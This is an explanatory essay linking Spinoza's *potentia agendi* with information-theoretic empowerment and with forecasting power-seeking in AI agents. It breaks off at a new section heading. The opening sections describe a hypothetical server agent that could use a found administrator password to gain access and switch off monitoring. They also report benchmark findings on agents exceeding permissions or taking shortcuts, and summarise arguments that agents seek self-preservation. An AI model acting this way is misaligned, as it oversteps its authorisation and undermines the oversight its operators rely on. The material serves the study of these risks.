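# Spinoza's Power of Acting, Empowerment and the Prediction of Power-Seeking in AI Agents

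## Having the capacity to act, measuring it, and seeking it

Power of acting (in Latin, *potentia agendi*) is the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's term for a thing's power to produce effects that follow from its own nature. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from rewards, empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what happens later. Both terms concern an agent's capacity to act. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, ask whether capable agents will tend to seek more of it.

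Suppose a company uses a language model agent, a program that uses a language model to issue commands on a computer, to clear old log files off a server. The agent's ordinary account has permission to delete those files. While looking for them, the agent lists a directory that also holds a configuration backup containing the administrator password. With that password, the agent could read every file on the machine, install software, create accounts and switch off the monitoring, none of which it needs to do to clear the logs.

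The agent has some capacity before it does anything: it can delete logs, list directories and open the backup. It gains capacity if it ends up with administrator rights, even if someone on the staff grants them by mistake. It acts in order to gain capacity if it opens the backup and tries to log in because of what the login would make possible. It may still gain nothing, since the password may have expired. It can also hold administrator rights for a year and never use them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates having power over someone from exercising it in much the same way. Bales takes power in general to be, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, a description that fits an administrator password well.

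Whether an agent already has a capacity or has yet to gain it depends on how many steps one looks ahead. The agent cannot read another user's mail with a single command, but it can with three, by opening the backup to get the password, logging in, and opening the mailbox. If all three steps are counted, an agent that could fetch the password already has much of the administrator's capacity, and logging in only reduces the number of steps left.

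An agent's motive for gaining power is harder to establish than the gain itself. In *SysAdmin*, a benchmark that puts language models in charge of a Linux machine, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) define the minimum permissions a task requires and flag an agent only when it exceeds them. One task asks for a new user with read-only access to the logs. An agent exceeds the minimum if it creates the user and also edits the permissions file to give itself administrator access without a password. The judges flag this whether or not the agent's written reasoning states a purpose, so the flag is better evidence of excess than of motive.

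In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) get closer to motive by comparing two versions of the same task. The agent has permission to take a shortcut in both versions, but the shortcut helps finish the task in only one. If the agent takes the shortcut more often when it helps, the shortcut's usefulness partly explains the choice. This inference requires no view about what the agent experiences. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung counts a system as having a goal when attributing that goal helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour.

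### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation the agent can be in. On the server, a state consists of the files on the disk and the account the agent is using. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as run a command. Each action leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it can assign different probabilities to several actions.

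Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply these terms to language models. They define the policy as depending on the model and its prompt, which can include the instructions, a memory of earlier steps and the model's own reasoning. The same model with different instructions therefore follows a different policy, and for prediction it may be a different agent. They also distinguish the state from what the agent observes of it, because a language model agent observes only text, and many sentences can describe the same state.

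A reward is a number that measures how good a state is by the task's standard. Clearing the logs might give a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Training favours the largest total reward over time, and Dung points out that reinforcement learning systems therefore learn actions that bring no immediate reward but lead to larger rewards later.

A discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 determines how much a delayed reward counts. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. Suppose one route earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 after three steps. At γ = 0.9, the slower route is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so it beats the quick one. At γ = 0.5, it is worth only 0.25, so the quick route is better.

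Fetching a password is usually a detour of this kind. In the log-clearing case, it leads to no larger reward. The two-step delay at γ = 0.9 cuts the value of the finished job from 1 to 0.81, so an agent that maximised reward on this task alone would leave the backup closed. If the agent earned a reward for every job it finished on that server over the next year, the detour could easily increase its total reward.

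### Mutual information in a two-button example

Rewards measure success at a particular task. To measure how much an agent can do without specifying a task, researchers borrowed mutual information from information theory. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes mutual information as the amount by which uncertainty about one variable falls once an observer knows another. The unit here is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

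A box has two buttons and two lamps. The left button always lights the left lamp, and the right button always lights the right lamp. Someone presses one of the buttons, each with probability one half. An observer who doesn't know which button the person pressed has one bit of uncertainty about which lamp is on. Learning which button it was removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit.

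If both buttons light the left lamp, there is no uncertainty about which lamp will light, so the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 if each press lights a lamp at random. The lamps then vary as much as they did with good wiring, but knowing which button was pressed doesn't help predict which lamp lights. If each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Variety in the outcomes therefore raises mutual information only when the actions control it.

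The mutual information between presses and outcomes depends on how a person presses the buttons as well as on how the box is wired. On a perfect box, a person who always presses the left button creates 0 bits, because the observer already knows what will happen. The same person could create 1 bit by choosing either button with equal probability. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, defines empowerment as the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and later states. Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. The person who always presses left has an empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of 0.

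An agent can have high empowerment without using it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) states that an agent calculating its empowerment works out how it could affect the world, but need not actually affect it.

### Why an agent might want more

The best-known reason to expect agents to seek capacity is the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. Bostrom (2012) holds in *The Superintelligent Will* that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

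His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Another example is keeping its final goals unchanged, because an agent that later wants something else will stop working for what it wants now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds resources, information and keeping one's options open to the usual examples, and suggests that many or all of them are forms of power-seeking.

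Bostrom infers how agents will behave from what would be useful to them. A password would help with many goals, whichever agent holds it, but whether a given agent will try to get one also depends on whether it notices the opportunity and whether anything counts more heavily against taking it, such as delay, the risk of discovery or an instruction to stay out. On noticing, Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is, other things being equal, more likely to recognise what has instrumental value. Most of the dispute over power-seeking concerns what else must be true for an agent to pursue what would be useful to it.

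### Three meanings of "predict"

Bostrom presents convergence as a way to predict an agent's behaviour when people know almost nothing about its final goals. "Predict" can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence.

Predicting a choice means forecasting which option a particular agent will take in a particular state, such as whether it will open the backup. Ranking agents means working out which of several agents is more prone to seek power across many states, as a company might do before choosing which model to run on its servers. Spotting means recognising, while the agent is at work, that it has just done something that raises its capacity. Spotting doesn't forecast the agent's next choice, but it does show what the agent can now do, and a monitor meant to step in before the next command depends on it.

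A measure can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another. For example, a score might measure how much capacity each option would add if the agent made the best use of it. Opening the backup would get the same high score for every agent with the same account on the same machine, whether cautious or grasping, so the score cannot rank the agents. If tests showed one agent taking unneeded passwords in 30 runs out of 100 and another in 1 out of 100, those results would clearly rank the two. But without further information, the best guess for either agent's next run would still be that it won't take any unneeded passwords.

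Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut, and varied the conditions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%, so a forecaster who always answered "no shortcut" would have been right about 95% of the time but missed every shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, taking the shortcut in roughly 17% of their runs, against about 2% for the other eight models. Knowing the model would therefore help a forecaster, and so would knowing the situation. Three of the seven tasks produced 84.9% of the cases, and blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline.

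Evaluators distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to choose. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure choose dangerous tools, reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that systems with similar capabilities can differ in propensity, and that these differences lead to predictable differences in performance. It studies milder propensities, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Neither paper tests empowerment, but both make it unsafe to assume that ranking agents by what they can do also ranks them by what they are inclined to do.

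Spotting can succeed where the other two fail, because the change in the agent's access is observable. Song and colleagues found that their estimate of effective empowerment was higher when an agent typed a valid password than an invalid one, and they suggest using the measure for monitoring. In their test, however, the agent needed the login to do its job. A rise in capacity looks the same whether or not the task required it, so a monitor would also need something like the *SysAdmin* baseline to tell an overreaching agent from an honest administrator.

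### Spinoza and the separate literatures

Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) was a Dutch philosopher whose major work, the *Ethics*, appeared the year he died. He arranged it like a geometry textbook, in five parts with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. Scholars cite it by part and proposition, so 3p6 is Part 3, proposition 6, which holds that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being.

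Historians of philosophy write about Spinoza's power of acting, computer scientists about empowerment, and alignment researchers about power-seeking, and these literatures developed separately. A search of work published up to December 2026 found nothing that equates Spinoza's power of acting with formal empowerment, though several papers connect related ideas. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares empowerment with POWER, a measure from alignment theory of how well placed an agent is to achieve many possible goals. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) connect empowerment with social theories of power, including those of Michel Foucault, Hannah Arendt and Pierre Bourdieu, in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*.

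Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, make the closest link between Spinoza and empowerment in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They say that an embodied agent's basic drive is to persist, call this drive *conatus* after Spinoza, and propose empowerment as a way to serve it. Once an agent is dead or broken, every action leads to the same state, so its empowerment is zero. They infer that an agent with more empowerment should, on average, be more likely to avoid such states. This makes empowerment a means to persisting, which is a different claim from saying that empowerment is the power of acting.

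Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, represent Spinoza's power mathematically as viability rather than empowerment. Their viability function P(x, t) is a system's capacity to persist in state x at time t. Joy is a positive rate of change in P, and sadness is a negative one. This keeps Spinoza's idea that feelings register a rise or fall in power, but leaves open how to calculate P for an actual system. Viability and empowerment can also diverge. A sealed time capsule, to use an example from outside the paper, may be very good at lasting for a century, but it has no actions to choose between during that time.

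## Spinoza's power of acting

Spinoza's account of power starts from causes. He wanted the same natural laws to apply to human feelings and everything else, and in the preface to Part 3 of the *Ethics* he promises to treat human actions and appetites as if they were "lines, planes, and bodies". Part 3, translated by Edwin Curley in *A Spinoza Reader* (1994), then opens with three definitions that build on one another.

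### Causes, actions and affects

Under the first definition (3d1), a cause is adequate if someone can clearly understand its effect through that cause alone. It is partial if the explanation needs other causes. Spinoza often uses examples from geometry. The angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because of what a triangle is, and anyone who understands triangles well enough can see why without considering anything else. Most everyday causes are partial. Grey (2024), in *Power*, gives the example of someone who sees a doughnut and, overcome by temptation, reaches for it. The person and the doughnut both help to cause the reach, and neither explains it alone.

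Spinoza uses this distinction to define acting (3d2). People act when they are the adequate cause of something that happens inside or outside them. When they are only a partial cause, something acts on them. Acting in this sense doesn't depend on effort or movement. The person lunging for the doughnut is passive in Spinoza's sense. Someone who sits still and works out a proof is acting, because each step follows from ideas that person already understands.

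It is hard to find an effect outside one's own body that fits this definition of acting. Spinoza holds as an axiom that when one body affects another, the result follows from the natures of both. The path of a kicked ball, for example, depends on the ball as well as the foot. Viljanen (2009), in *Spinoza's Actualist Model of Power*, traces this objection to Martha Kneale and thinks it has a fairly satisfactory answer, which he gives in another work. The difficulty is less severe on Grey's reading, in which a thing is active to the degree that its own power is enough to produce what happens. A strong swimmer crossing a calm lake is then more active than a weak one whom the current carries most of the way, even though both need the water.

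Spinoza first mentions the power of acting in the third definition (3d3), where he defines an affect. An affect is an affection of the body, meaning a modification of its condition, that increases or decreases its power of acting, together with the idea of that modification. Spinoza also includes affections that aid or restrain this power, but he doesn't explain in the definition how aiding differs from increasing.

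The definition doesn't include the cause of the change. If a letter with good news cheers someone up, the affect is the change in the reader together with the reader's idea of it, and the letter is only a cause. The affect is also distinct from the level of power that the reader ends up with. Spinoza explains at the end of Part 3 that joy is a passage to a greater perfection, so a man born with that perfection would have it without joy. This distinction may be easier to miss in Jonathan Bennett's freer translation, Spinoza's *Ethics Demonstrated in Geometrical Order* (2004), which has "states of a body" where Curley has "affections", because a state might sound like a level.

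In modern notation, an affect resembles the difference P₁ − P₀, where P₀ is the power of acting before the change and P₁ the power after it. The difference is positive in joy and negative in sadness. It can also be zero, since Spinoza assumes that some affections leave the power unchanged, but these don't count as affects. Someone recovering from flu and someone coming down with it may have the same power of acting at a given moment, while the first person's power is increasing and the second's is decreasing.

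People can gain power without being the adequate cause of the gain. Spinoza calls the affect an action if they are its adequate cause and a passion if they are not. For example, a good meal cooked by someone else can raise the eater's power of acting, although the eater was partly passive in gaining it.

### The striving to persevere

Spinoza next argues that each thing uses its power to keep itself in existence. He first claims that only an external cause can destroy a thing (3p4). A thing's definition states what makes it that thing, so nothing in the thing, considered alone, could destroy it. He infers that two things cannot belong to the same subject if one can destroy the other (3p5), because the subject could then destroy itself. Each thing therefore opposes whatever could end its existence, and strives to persevere in its being (3p6). This striving, the *conatus*, is nothing but the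 thing's "actual essence" (3p7). It has no built-in time limit (3p8), because a thing that could strive only for a fixed time would contain the cause of its own end.

The striving requires no awareness or plan. As Grey points out, Spinoza's view covers rocks, icebergs and stars. Spinoza calls the striving desire in human beings, who are conscious of it. He holds that people judge a thing to be good because they strive for it, not the reverse (3p9s).

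Grey reports that many readers have doubted the argument. Some have thought it rules out rational suicide, though recent scholars have disputed this. A candle that burns itself out looks like a counterexample to 3p4, and a defender of Spinoza has to count the flame and the air as external causes. Even if 3p4 is true, 3p6 may not follow, because a thing that never destroys itself might also do nothing to stop other things from destroying it, like a stone lying under a falling hammer. Spinoza relies on 3p5 for this step, but 3p5 concerns things in the same subject, and the hammer is outside the stone.

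The argument is more convincing to someone who already accepts the metaphysics of Part 1. Spinoza uses "God" to mean the single substance that he also calls Nature, and he holds that every finite thing expresses the power by which God exists and acts. On this view, a stone is a small share of that power, and its holding together when a hammer hits it is part of that share.

### Joy, sadness and growing stronger

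Spinoza connects persevering with growing stronger through joy and sadness. He holds that mind and body are one thing, which people conceive either as thought or as extension. Neither can therefore act on the other (3p2), but the idea of anything that raises or lowers the body's power of acting also raises or lowers the mind's power of thinking (3p11). In the note to that proposition, Spinoza defines joy as the passion by which the mind passes to a greater perfection, and sadness as the passion by which it passes to a lesser one. Joy, sadness and desire are his only primary affects, and he builds the others from them. Love, for example, is joy accompanied by the idea of an external cause.

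For Spinoza, a thing passes to a greater perfection when its power of acting increases while it remains the same kind of thing. In the preface to Part 4 of the *Ethics*, which Viljanen quotes, he remarks that turning a horse into a man would destroy it as surely as turning it into an insect.

Spinoza's physics explains how a thing can change a lot and remain itself. A composite body, such as a horse's, consists of smaller bodies that pass their motions to each other in a fixed way. In Part 2, Spinoza argues that such a body keeps its nature when new parts of the same kind replace old ones, when its parts grow or shrink in proportion, and when the whole body moves.

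This creates a problem for 3p7, where Spinoza identifies a thing's power with its essence. If the essence stays the same while the power varies, the two cannot be identical. Naaman-Zauderer (2024), in *Acquiescentia and Power in Spinoza's Ethics*, resolves the conflict by distinguishing two senses of "power of acting". The first is the fixed force that makes a thing the individual it is for as long as it exists, and the second is the changing set of particular strivings that follow from that force. She points to a passage in which Spinoza uses "desire" both for a man's essence and for the desires that come and go as things affect him. If she is right, joy and sadness are changes only in the variable power, and someone could know a thing's essence without knowing how powerful it is at a given moment.

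Spinoza makes growth explicit in 3p12, where he holds that the mind strives, as far as it can, to imagine whatever increases or aids the body's power of acting. He uses "imagine" to mean regarding an external thing as present. He argues that while the mind imagines a thing, the body is in a state that involves that thing's nature. So while the mind imagines things that raise the body's power, the body is in a state that raises it, and by 3p11 the mind's power of thinking rises too. A mind that strives to persevere will therefore strive to imagine such things.

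According to Melamed's *When Having Too Much Power Is Harmful*, commentators commonly take this to mean that people always strive for more power. Melamed cites Michael Della Rocca's argument that accumulating power is the best insurance against unknown threats, but also finds in Spinoza a warning that a state can have too much power. The proposition itself concerns only what the mind strives to imagine. Spinoza brings in action a little later, when he says that someone who loves a thing strives to keep it present and preserve it (3p13s).

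Imagination can also mislead people about their own power. A proud man feels real joy, but his joy is poor evidence of what he can do. Spinoza calls pride a sort of madness, in which a man dreams with his eyes open that he can do everything he achieves in his imagination.

### Two Latin words for power

The English word "power" translates two words that Spinoza uses differently. *Potentia*, the word in *potentia agendi*, is a thing's ability to bring about effects. According to Grey, *potestas* typically means the power that political institutions have the authority to wield. Viljanen reports Steven Barbone's broader suggestion that *potestas* is the control an individual may gain over its environment by exercising its *potentia*. A fever reduces a king's *potentia* but may leave his *potestas* unchanged.

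*Potestas* also depends on the people subject to it. Grey relates that Spinoza, in his *Political Treatise*, denies that rulers have the power to make people honour things that disgust them, because no subject can obey such a command.

Spinoza never explicitly defines *potentia*. Grey reconstructs an implicit theory from remarks scattered over several works, but cautions that Spinoza does not present them as a single theory. Grey's first thesis is that a thing's essence constitutes its power. This seems odd, because a hammer's power to drive nails would then be essential to it, yet a small child swinging the same hammer probably won't drive one. Grey suggests Spinoza could reply that the hammer is only a partial cause, so its essence explains part of the result and the essence of whoever swings it explains another part.

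Grey next claims that anything that exists has a power that actually produces some effect. Spinoza ends Part 1 by asserting that some effect follows from the nature of everything that exists (1p36), so a thing that had no effects would not exist.

Grey also holds that a thing's power, considered apart from outside causes, produces only effects that preserve the thing. This restates the *conatus* without mentioning goals. The claim is demanding, since it implies that if a woman whistles on her way to work, either the whistling helps to preserve her or something other than her own nature is partly responsible for it. Spinoza can easily accept the second alternative, because he thinks people are partial causes of most of what they do.

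### Whether any power goes unused

Viljanen argues that for Spinoza nothing has unused power, which is a stronger claim than that everything is always producing some effect. The argument begins with God. Spinoza holds that everything God can produce follows from God's nature with the same necessity as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the nature of a triangle. His opponents held that God could not create everything he understood, because he would then have nothing left to create and would have exhausted his omnipotence. Spinoza replies that this undermines the omnipotence they want to defend, because they have to admit that God understands infinitely many things he could create and yet will never be able to create.

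Viljanen calls this an actualist model of power because it contains no unrealised possibilities. He contrasts it with the Aristotelian tradition, in which a seed has the power to become a tree but begins to exercise it only in suitable conditions. Spinoza's God has no unexercised power of this kind.

Viljanen then extends the model to finite things, suggesting that "all finite individuals always do everything they can". A person's total power may change over time, but all of it is in use at any given moment. The share that goes into actions varies, and Viljanen uses "power of acting" only for that share. The rest goes into effects that the person only partly causes. A man fleeing from a dog in terror and a man calmly solving an equation are both using all their power, but a smaller share of the frightened man's power is power of acting. All of God's power is power of acting, because nothing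 outside God could help to cause anything.

The extension has good support in the proof of 3p7, where Spinoza says that things can produce only what follows necessarily from their determinate nature. But he also writes about what a body is "capable" of, which seems to include things it is not doing now. It would be odd to say that a pianist loses the ability to play when she falls asleep and regains it when she wakes. Yet Spinoza comes surprisingly close to saying this in the note to 3p2, where he remarks that a sleeper's mind lacks its waking power of thinking.

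A less drastic way to reconcile the two is to treat the pianist's ability as an actual structure in her hands and brain, which always has some effect and would help to produce music if she were awake and at a piano. Her apparently unused power would then be a fact about what this same partial cause would contribute alongside different causes. Most people would still find it surprising that, on the actualist reading, someone who carries the key to a locked room for a year and never uses it has no extra power from being able to open the room, unless carrying the key has already changed what that person does or thinks.

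### Whether power of acting has a size

Spinoza writes about power as though it came in amounts. It rises and falls, and one affect can be as great as another (3p17). Descartes had already given a rule for a related quantity, a body's force. As Viljanen explains, Descartes took this force to be the body's tendency to persist in its present state, and its strength depended on the body's size and speed. Spinoza gives no such rule for the power of acting, and he thought people knew very little about it. "No one has yet determined what the body can do", he writes in the note to 3p2, citing sleepwalkers, who do things they would not dare to do awake.

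People cannot measure their own power by introspection either. As Naaman-Zauderer explains, Spinoza thinks the mind knows its own body only through ideas of how other things affect that body. These ideas are confused because they involve the external things as well as the body. Someone who feels stronger after a glass of wine perceives the wine and the body together.

In a note in Part 2 (2p13s), Spinoza compares bodies to explain how the human mind surpasses other minds. The more capable a body is of doing or undergoing many things at once, the more its mind can perceive at once, and the more a body's actions depend on itself alone, the more distinctly its mind can understand.

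One person can have more range than another but less independence. Suppose Anna plays ten instruments but only copies her teacher, while Ben plays two and writes his own music. Spinoza gives no rule for weighing Anna's greater range against Ben's greater independence. Independence is closer to his definition of acting, since it means being the adequate cause of what one does. But if only independence counted, a hermit who did one simple thing entirely by himself might have more power of acting than either of them.

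Range is also hard to count. An arm has two positions if we count only up and down, but 180 if we count every whole number of degrees from 1 to 180. Nothing about the arm makes either count the right one, so any number for its range depends on which differences the person counting chooses to recognise.

In Part 4, Spinoza uses range as a test of what is good for people. In a proposition that Viljanen quotes (4p38), he calls a thing useful if it enables the human body to be affected in more ways, or to affect other bodies in more ways, and harmful if it does the reverse. Being affected in more ways can help a person do more. Someone with a trained ear, for example, can do more because they hear differences between notes that an untrained listener misses. Viljanen notes the drawback that talented people are also sensitive to many different kinds of sorrow.

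An increase in the power of one part of the body does not always increase the power of the whole. In the note to 3p11, Spinoza distinguishes pleasure, which affects one part of a person more than the rest, from cheerfulness, which affects all parts equally. He later argues that pleasure can be excessive and bad (*Ethics*, trans. R. H. M. Elwes, 1997, 4p43). An affect in one part can be so strong that it stops the body from being affected in other ways, as when a drinker loses interest in everything but the next drink.

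Suppose four parts of a body each start with a power of 5, and a pleasure raises one part to 12 while the others fall to 4. The sum rises from 20 to 24, although three of the four parts can now do less. By the test of 4p38, the change could still be harmful. So the power of the whole cannot be the sum of the powers of its parts, and Spinoza does not say what should replace the sum.

Harmful pleasure is also hard to fit into Spinoza's definitions, because he treats pleasure as a kind of joy and defines joy as an increase in power. In *Spinoza on Emotion and Akrasia*, Remmelzwaal (2015) finds three problems in the definitions of pleasure, pain, cheerfulness and melancholy, and proposes slightly altered ones. He also argues that when Spinoza says joy increases the body's power, Spinoza most likely means that the heart and perhaps other internal organs change in a way that benefits bodily health.

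A doctor could measure some of that, but the evidence for this reading is indirect. Spinoza describes what happens in a joyful body only very abstractly, so Remmelzwaal relies on an earlier work of Spinoza's and on what Descartes and Thomas Hobbes wrote about the bodily process. Health also brings back the problem of combining parts, since there is no common unit for weighing a stronger heart against a weaker liver.

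Spinoza comes close to defining zero power, but he gives no unit for measuring power. He holds that everything that exists produces some effect (1p36), so a thing with no power at all does not exist. God's power, at the other extreme, is infinite and never changes. Without a fixed point between zero and infinity, nobody can say whether one person's gain in power is twice another's. The ratio of motion and rest among a body's parts cannot measure its power either, because that ratio must stay the same for the body to remain the same individual, while its power goes up and down. Yamaki and Churiki's viability function therefore needs a numerical scale that they cannot take from Spinoza.

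His text better supports an ordering, in which a person has more, less or the same power today as yesterday. Even an ordering is doubtful between things of different natures. In Part 3, Proposition 55, Spinoza argues that nobody wants a power of acting that belongs only to another thing's nature and is foreign to his own. People envy their equals, but they don't envy trees for being tall or lions for being strong. Spinoza is explaining envy here, and he doesn't say that the powers of a man and a lion can't be compared. The preface to Part 4 gives a stronger reason for doubt, because Spinoza writes there that a rise in a thing's power has to be understood through that thing's own nature. A lion that becomes stronger and a man who learns geometry may therefore be improving by different standards.

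Grey draws a related consequence from one prominent interpretation of Spinoza, on which each individual has an actual essence that belongs to it alone. Since essence constitutes power, no two things could then have precisely the same power. They might still have the same amount of power, as two different paintings can sell for the same price, but only if power has a common measure.

Yet Spinoza believed that some comparisons across kinds were possible. In 2p13s he says that all individuals are animate in different degrees and sets out to show how the human mind surpasses the others. He ranks minds by the range and independence of their bodies, so the ranking is clear only where one body has more of both.

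## Empowerment in reinforcement learning

Spinoza gave the power of acting no unit, but empowerment is measured in bits, a unit that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv took from information theory when they introduced the measure in 2005. They wanted a utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse for an agent) that would work for any agent without a goal. Most utility functions fit one system and one task, so a designer has to write a new one each time.

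*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) lists some of these specialised scores: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group, the money in someone's bank account. Each tracks how many things the individual can do. A bacterium with plenty of sugar lives longer and can reach more places, and a high-ranking chimpanzee has more mates to choose from. In the board game Othello, a player with more available moves is, on average, better off.

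The number of actions available to an agent is a simple but unreliable measure of its control, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result. This agent has no control, so an agent with only two actions has more if it can reliably use them to bring about two states it can tell apart.

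The three researchers count only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result.

### The formula

For an agent that starts in state s and takes n actions, empowerment is

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the possible sequences of n actions.

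Aⁿ is the sequence of actions, such as "left, left, up". Sₙ is the state after the last action or, in the original version, the agent's sensor reading at that point. I is the mutual information between the two, in bits, and "| s" means the calculation starts from a known state, s.

A table of probabilities, p(sₙ | aⁿ), gives the chance of each later state after each action sequence. Information theorists call such a table a channel, and its capacity is the largest mutual information it allows between the actions and the later state. The agent's body and surroundings fix the table, so only the probabilities of the action sequences vary in the search for the maximum. Klyubin and colleagues therefore ask what an agent with "free will" could do if it could perform any sequence, regardless of what it usually does.

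The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used to score the state, not to forecast what the agent will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their introduction, *Empowerment*, that even an agent that seeks high empowerment doesn't choose its actions with those probabilities.

### Three cases in numbers

Suppose an agent has 20 possible action sequences, and each leads with certainty to one of eight distinguishable states. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When outcomes are certain, the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the final state, which is greatest when all eight states are equally likely. Choosing all 20 sequences equally often may not make the states equally likely. If 13 of the sequences led to the same state, the agent would end up there 65% of the time, and the mutual information would be only about 1.92 bits.

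In a deterministic world with discrete states, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach in a given number of steps, so each extra bit doubles that number. One of the first examples was an agent on an unlimited grid that could move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences but only 61 final cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

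The box with two buttons and two lamps is the simplest noisy case. Its figure of about 0.53 bits, when the wrong lamp lights 10% of the time, comes from

1 − (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The box lights the correct lamp nine times in ten but loses almost half of its empowerment. If the wrong lamp always lit, the empowerment would be 1 bit again, because a person who wanted the left-hand lamp could press the right-hand button.

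If the actions change nothing, every row of the table is the same. The mutual information is then zero for any choice of probabilities, so empowerment is 0 bits however many actions there are.

### Diversity minus unpredictability

Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. H(S) rewards variety, and subtracting H(S | A) removes the variety that the agent doesn't control.

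Random noise does not increase empowerment because it adds as much to H(S | A) as to H(S). If each of two buttons lights one of eight lamps at random, H(S) and H(S | A) are both 3 bits, so empowerment is 0. If there is also a ninth lamp that the left button always switches on and the right button always switches off, H(S) rises to 4 bits and H(S | A) stays at 3, so empowerment is 1 bit.

Noise lowers empowerment when it interferes with something the agent would otherwise control. In the faulty two-lamp box, H(S) is still 1 bit, but H(S | A) rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between diversity that comes from intentional control and from chance.

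### How researchers calculate it

In a small world without chance, a program can calculate empowerment by counting the reachable states. With noise, it has to search for the best probabilities to give the action sequences, usually with an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published in 1972. The algorithm starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It then works out the average distribution of outcomes, calculates how far each sequence's outcomes depart from that average, and raises the probability of sequences with distinctive outcomes. It repeats these calculations with the new probabilities until the estimate settles.

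Suppose one button always lights the left lamp, a second always lights the right lamp, and a third lights either at random. The algorithm starts by giving each button a probability of one third, so each lamp lights half the time. The outcomes of the first two buttons each depart from this average by 1 bit and those of the third by 0 bits, so the first estimate of empowerment is two thirds of a bit. The algorithm then multiplies each probability by 2 to the power of its button's departure and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The new estimate is 0.8 bits, and the next two are 0.89 and 0.94. The third button's probability shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches 1 bit, so having a useless button doesn't reduce the agent's empowerment.

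The method becomes too slow as the number of steps grows. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. With five actions, ten steps allow about 9.8 million sequences.

For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to estimate the mutual information. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trace this approach to Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende, who in 2015 trained a network to work out an agent's actions from their results. If the network can do this well, the actions must have left a mark on the world. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the one-step version. The network learns q(a | s, s′), its guess at the probability that action a led from state s to state s′. Where π(a | s)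 is the probability that the agent's policy chose a, the average of

log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

can never exceed the true mutual information. Researchers call such an estimate a variational lower bound.

If an agent chooses among four moves with equal probability and each leads to a different cell, the true value is 2 bits. If a network gives the correct move a probability of only one half each time, the estimate is log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.25 = 1 bit. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the network hasn't yet learned to detect the agent's control.

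Empowerment also depends on how finely we measure states that vary continuously. The arm has 1 bit of empowerment if we count two positions and about 7.5 bits if we count 180. With perfect precision, there would be no limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) avoids this by setting a finite resolution, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's sensor. The amount of noise affects the number of bits, but it may not affect which state scores highest. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that if an agent's actions have deterministic results, adding a little noise lowers every state's score equally. We could then rank one agent's states, but without a fixed scale. Spinoza's text supports roughly the same kind of ranking for the power of acting.

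### Choices that change the answer

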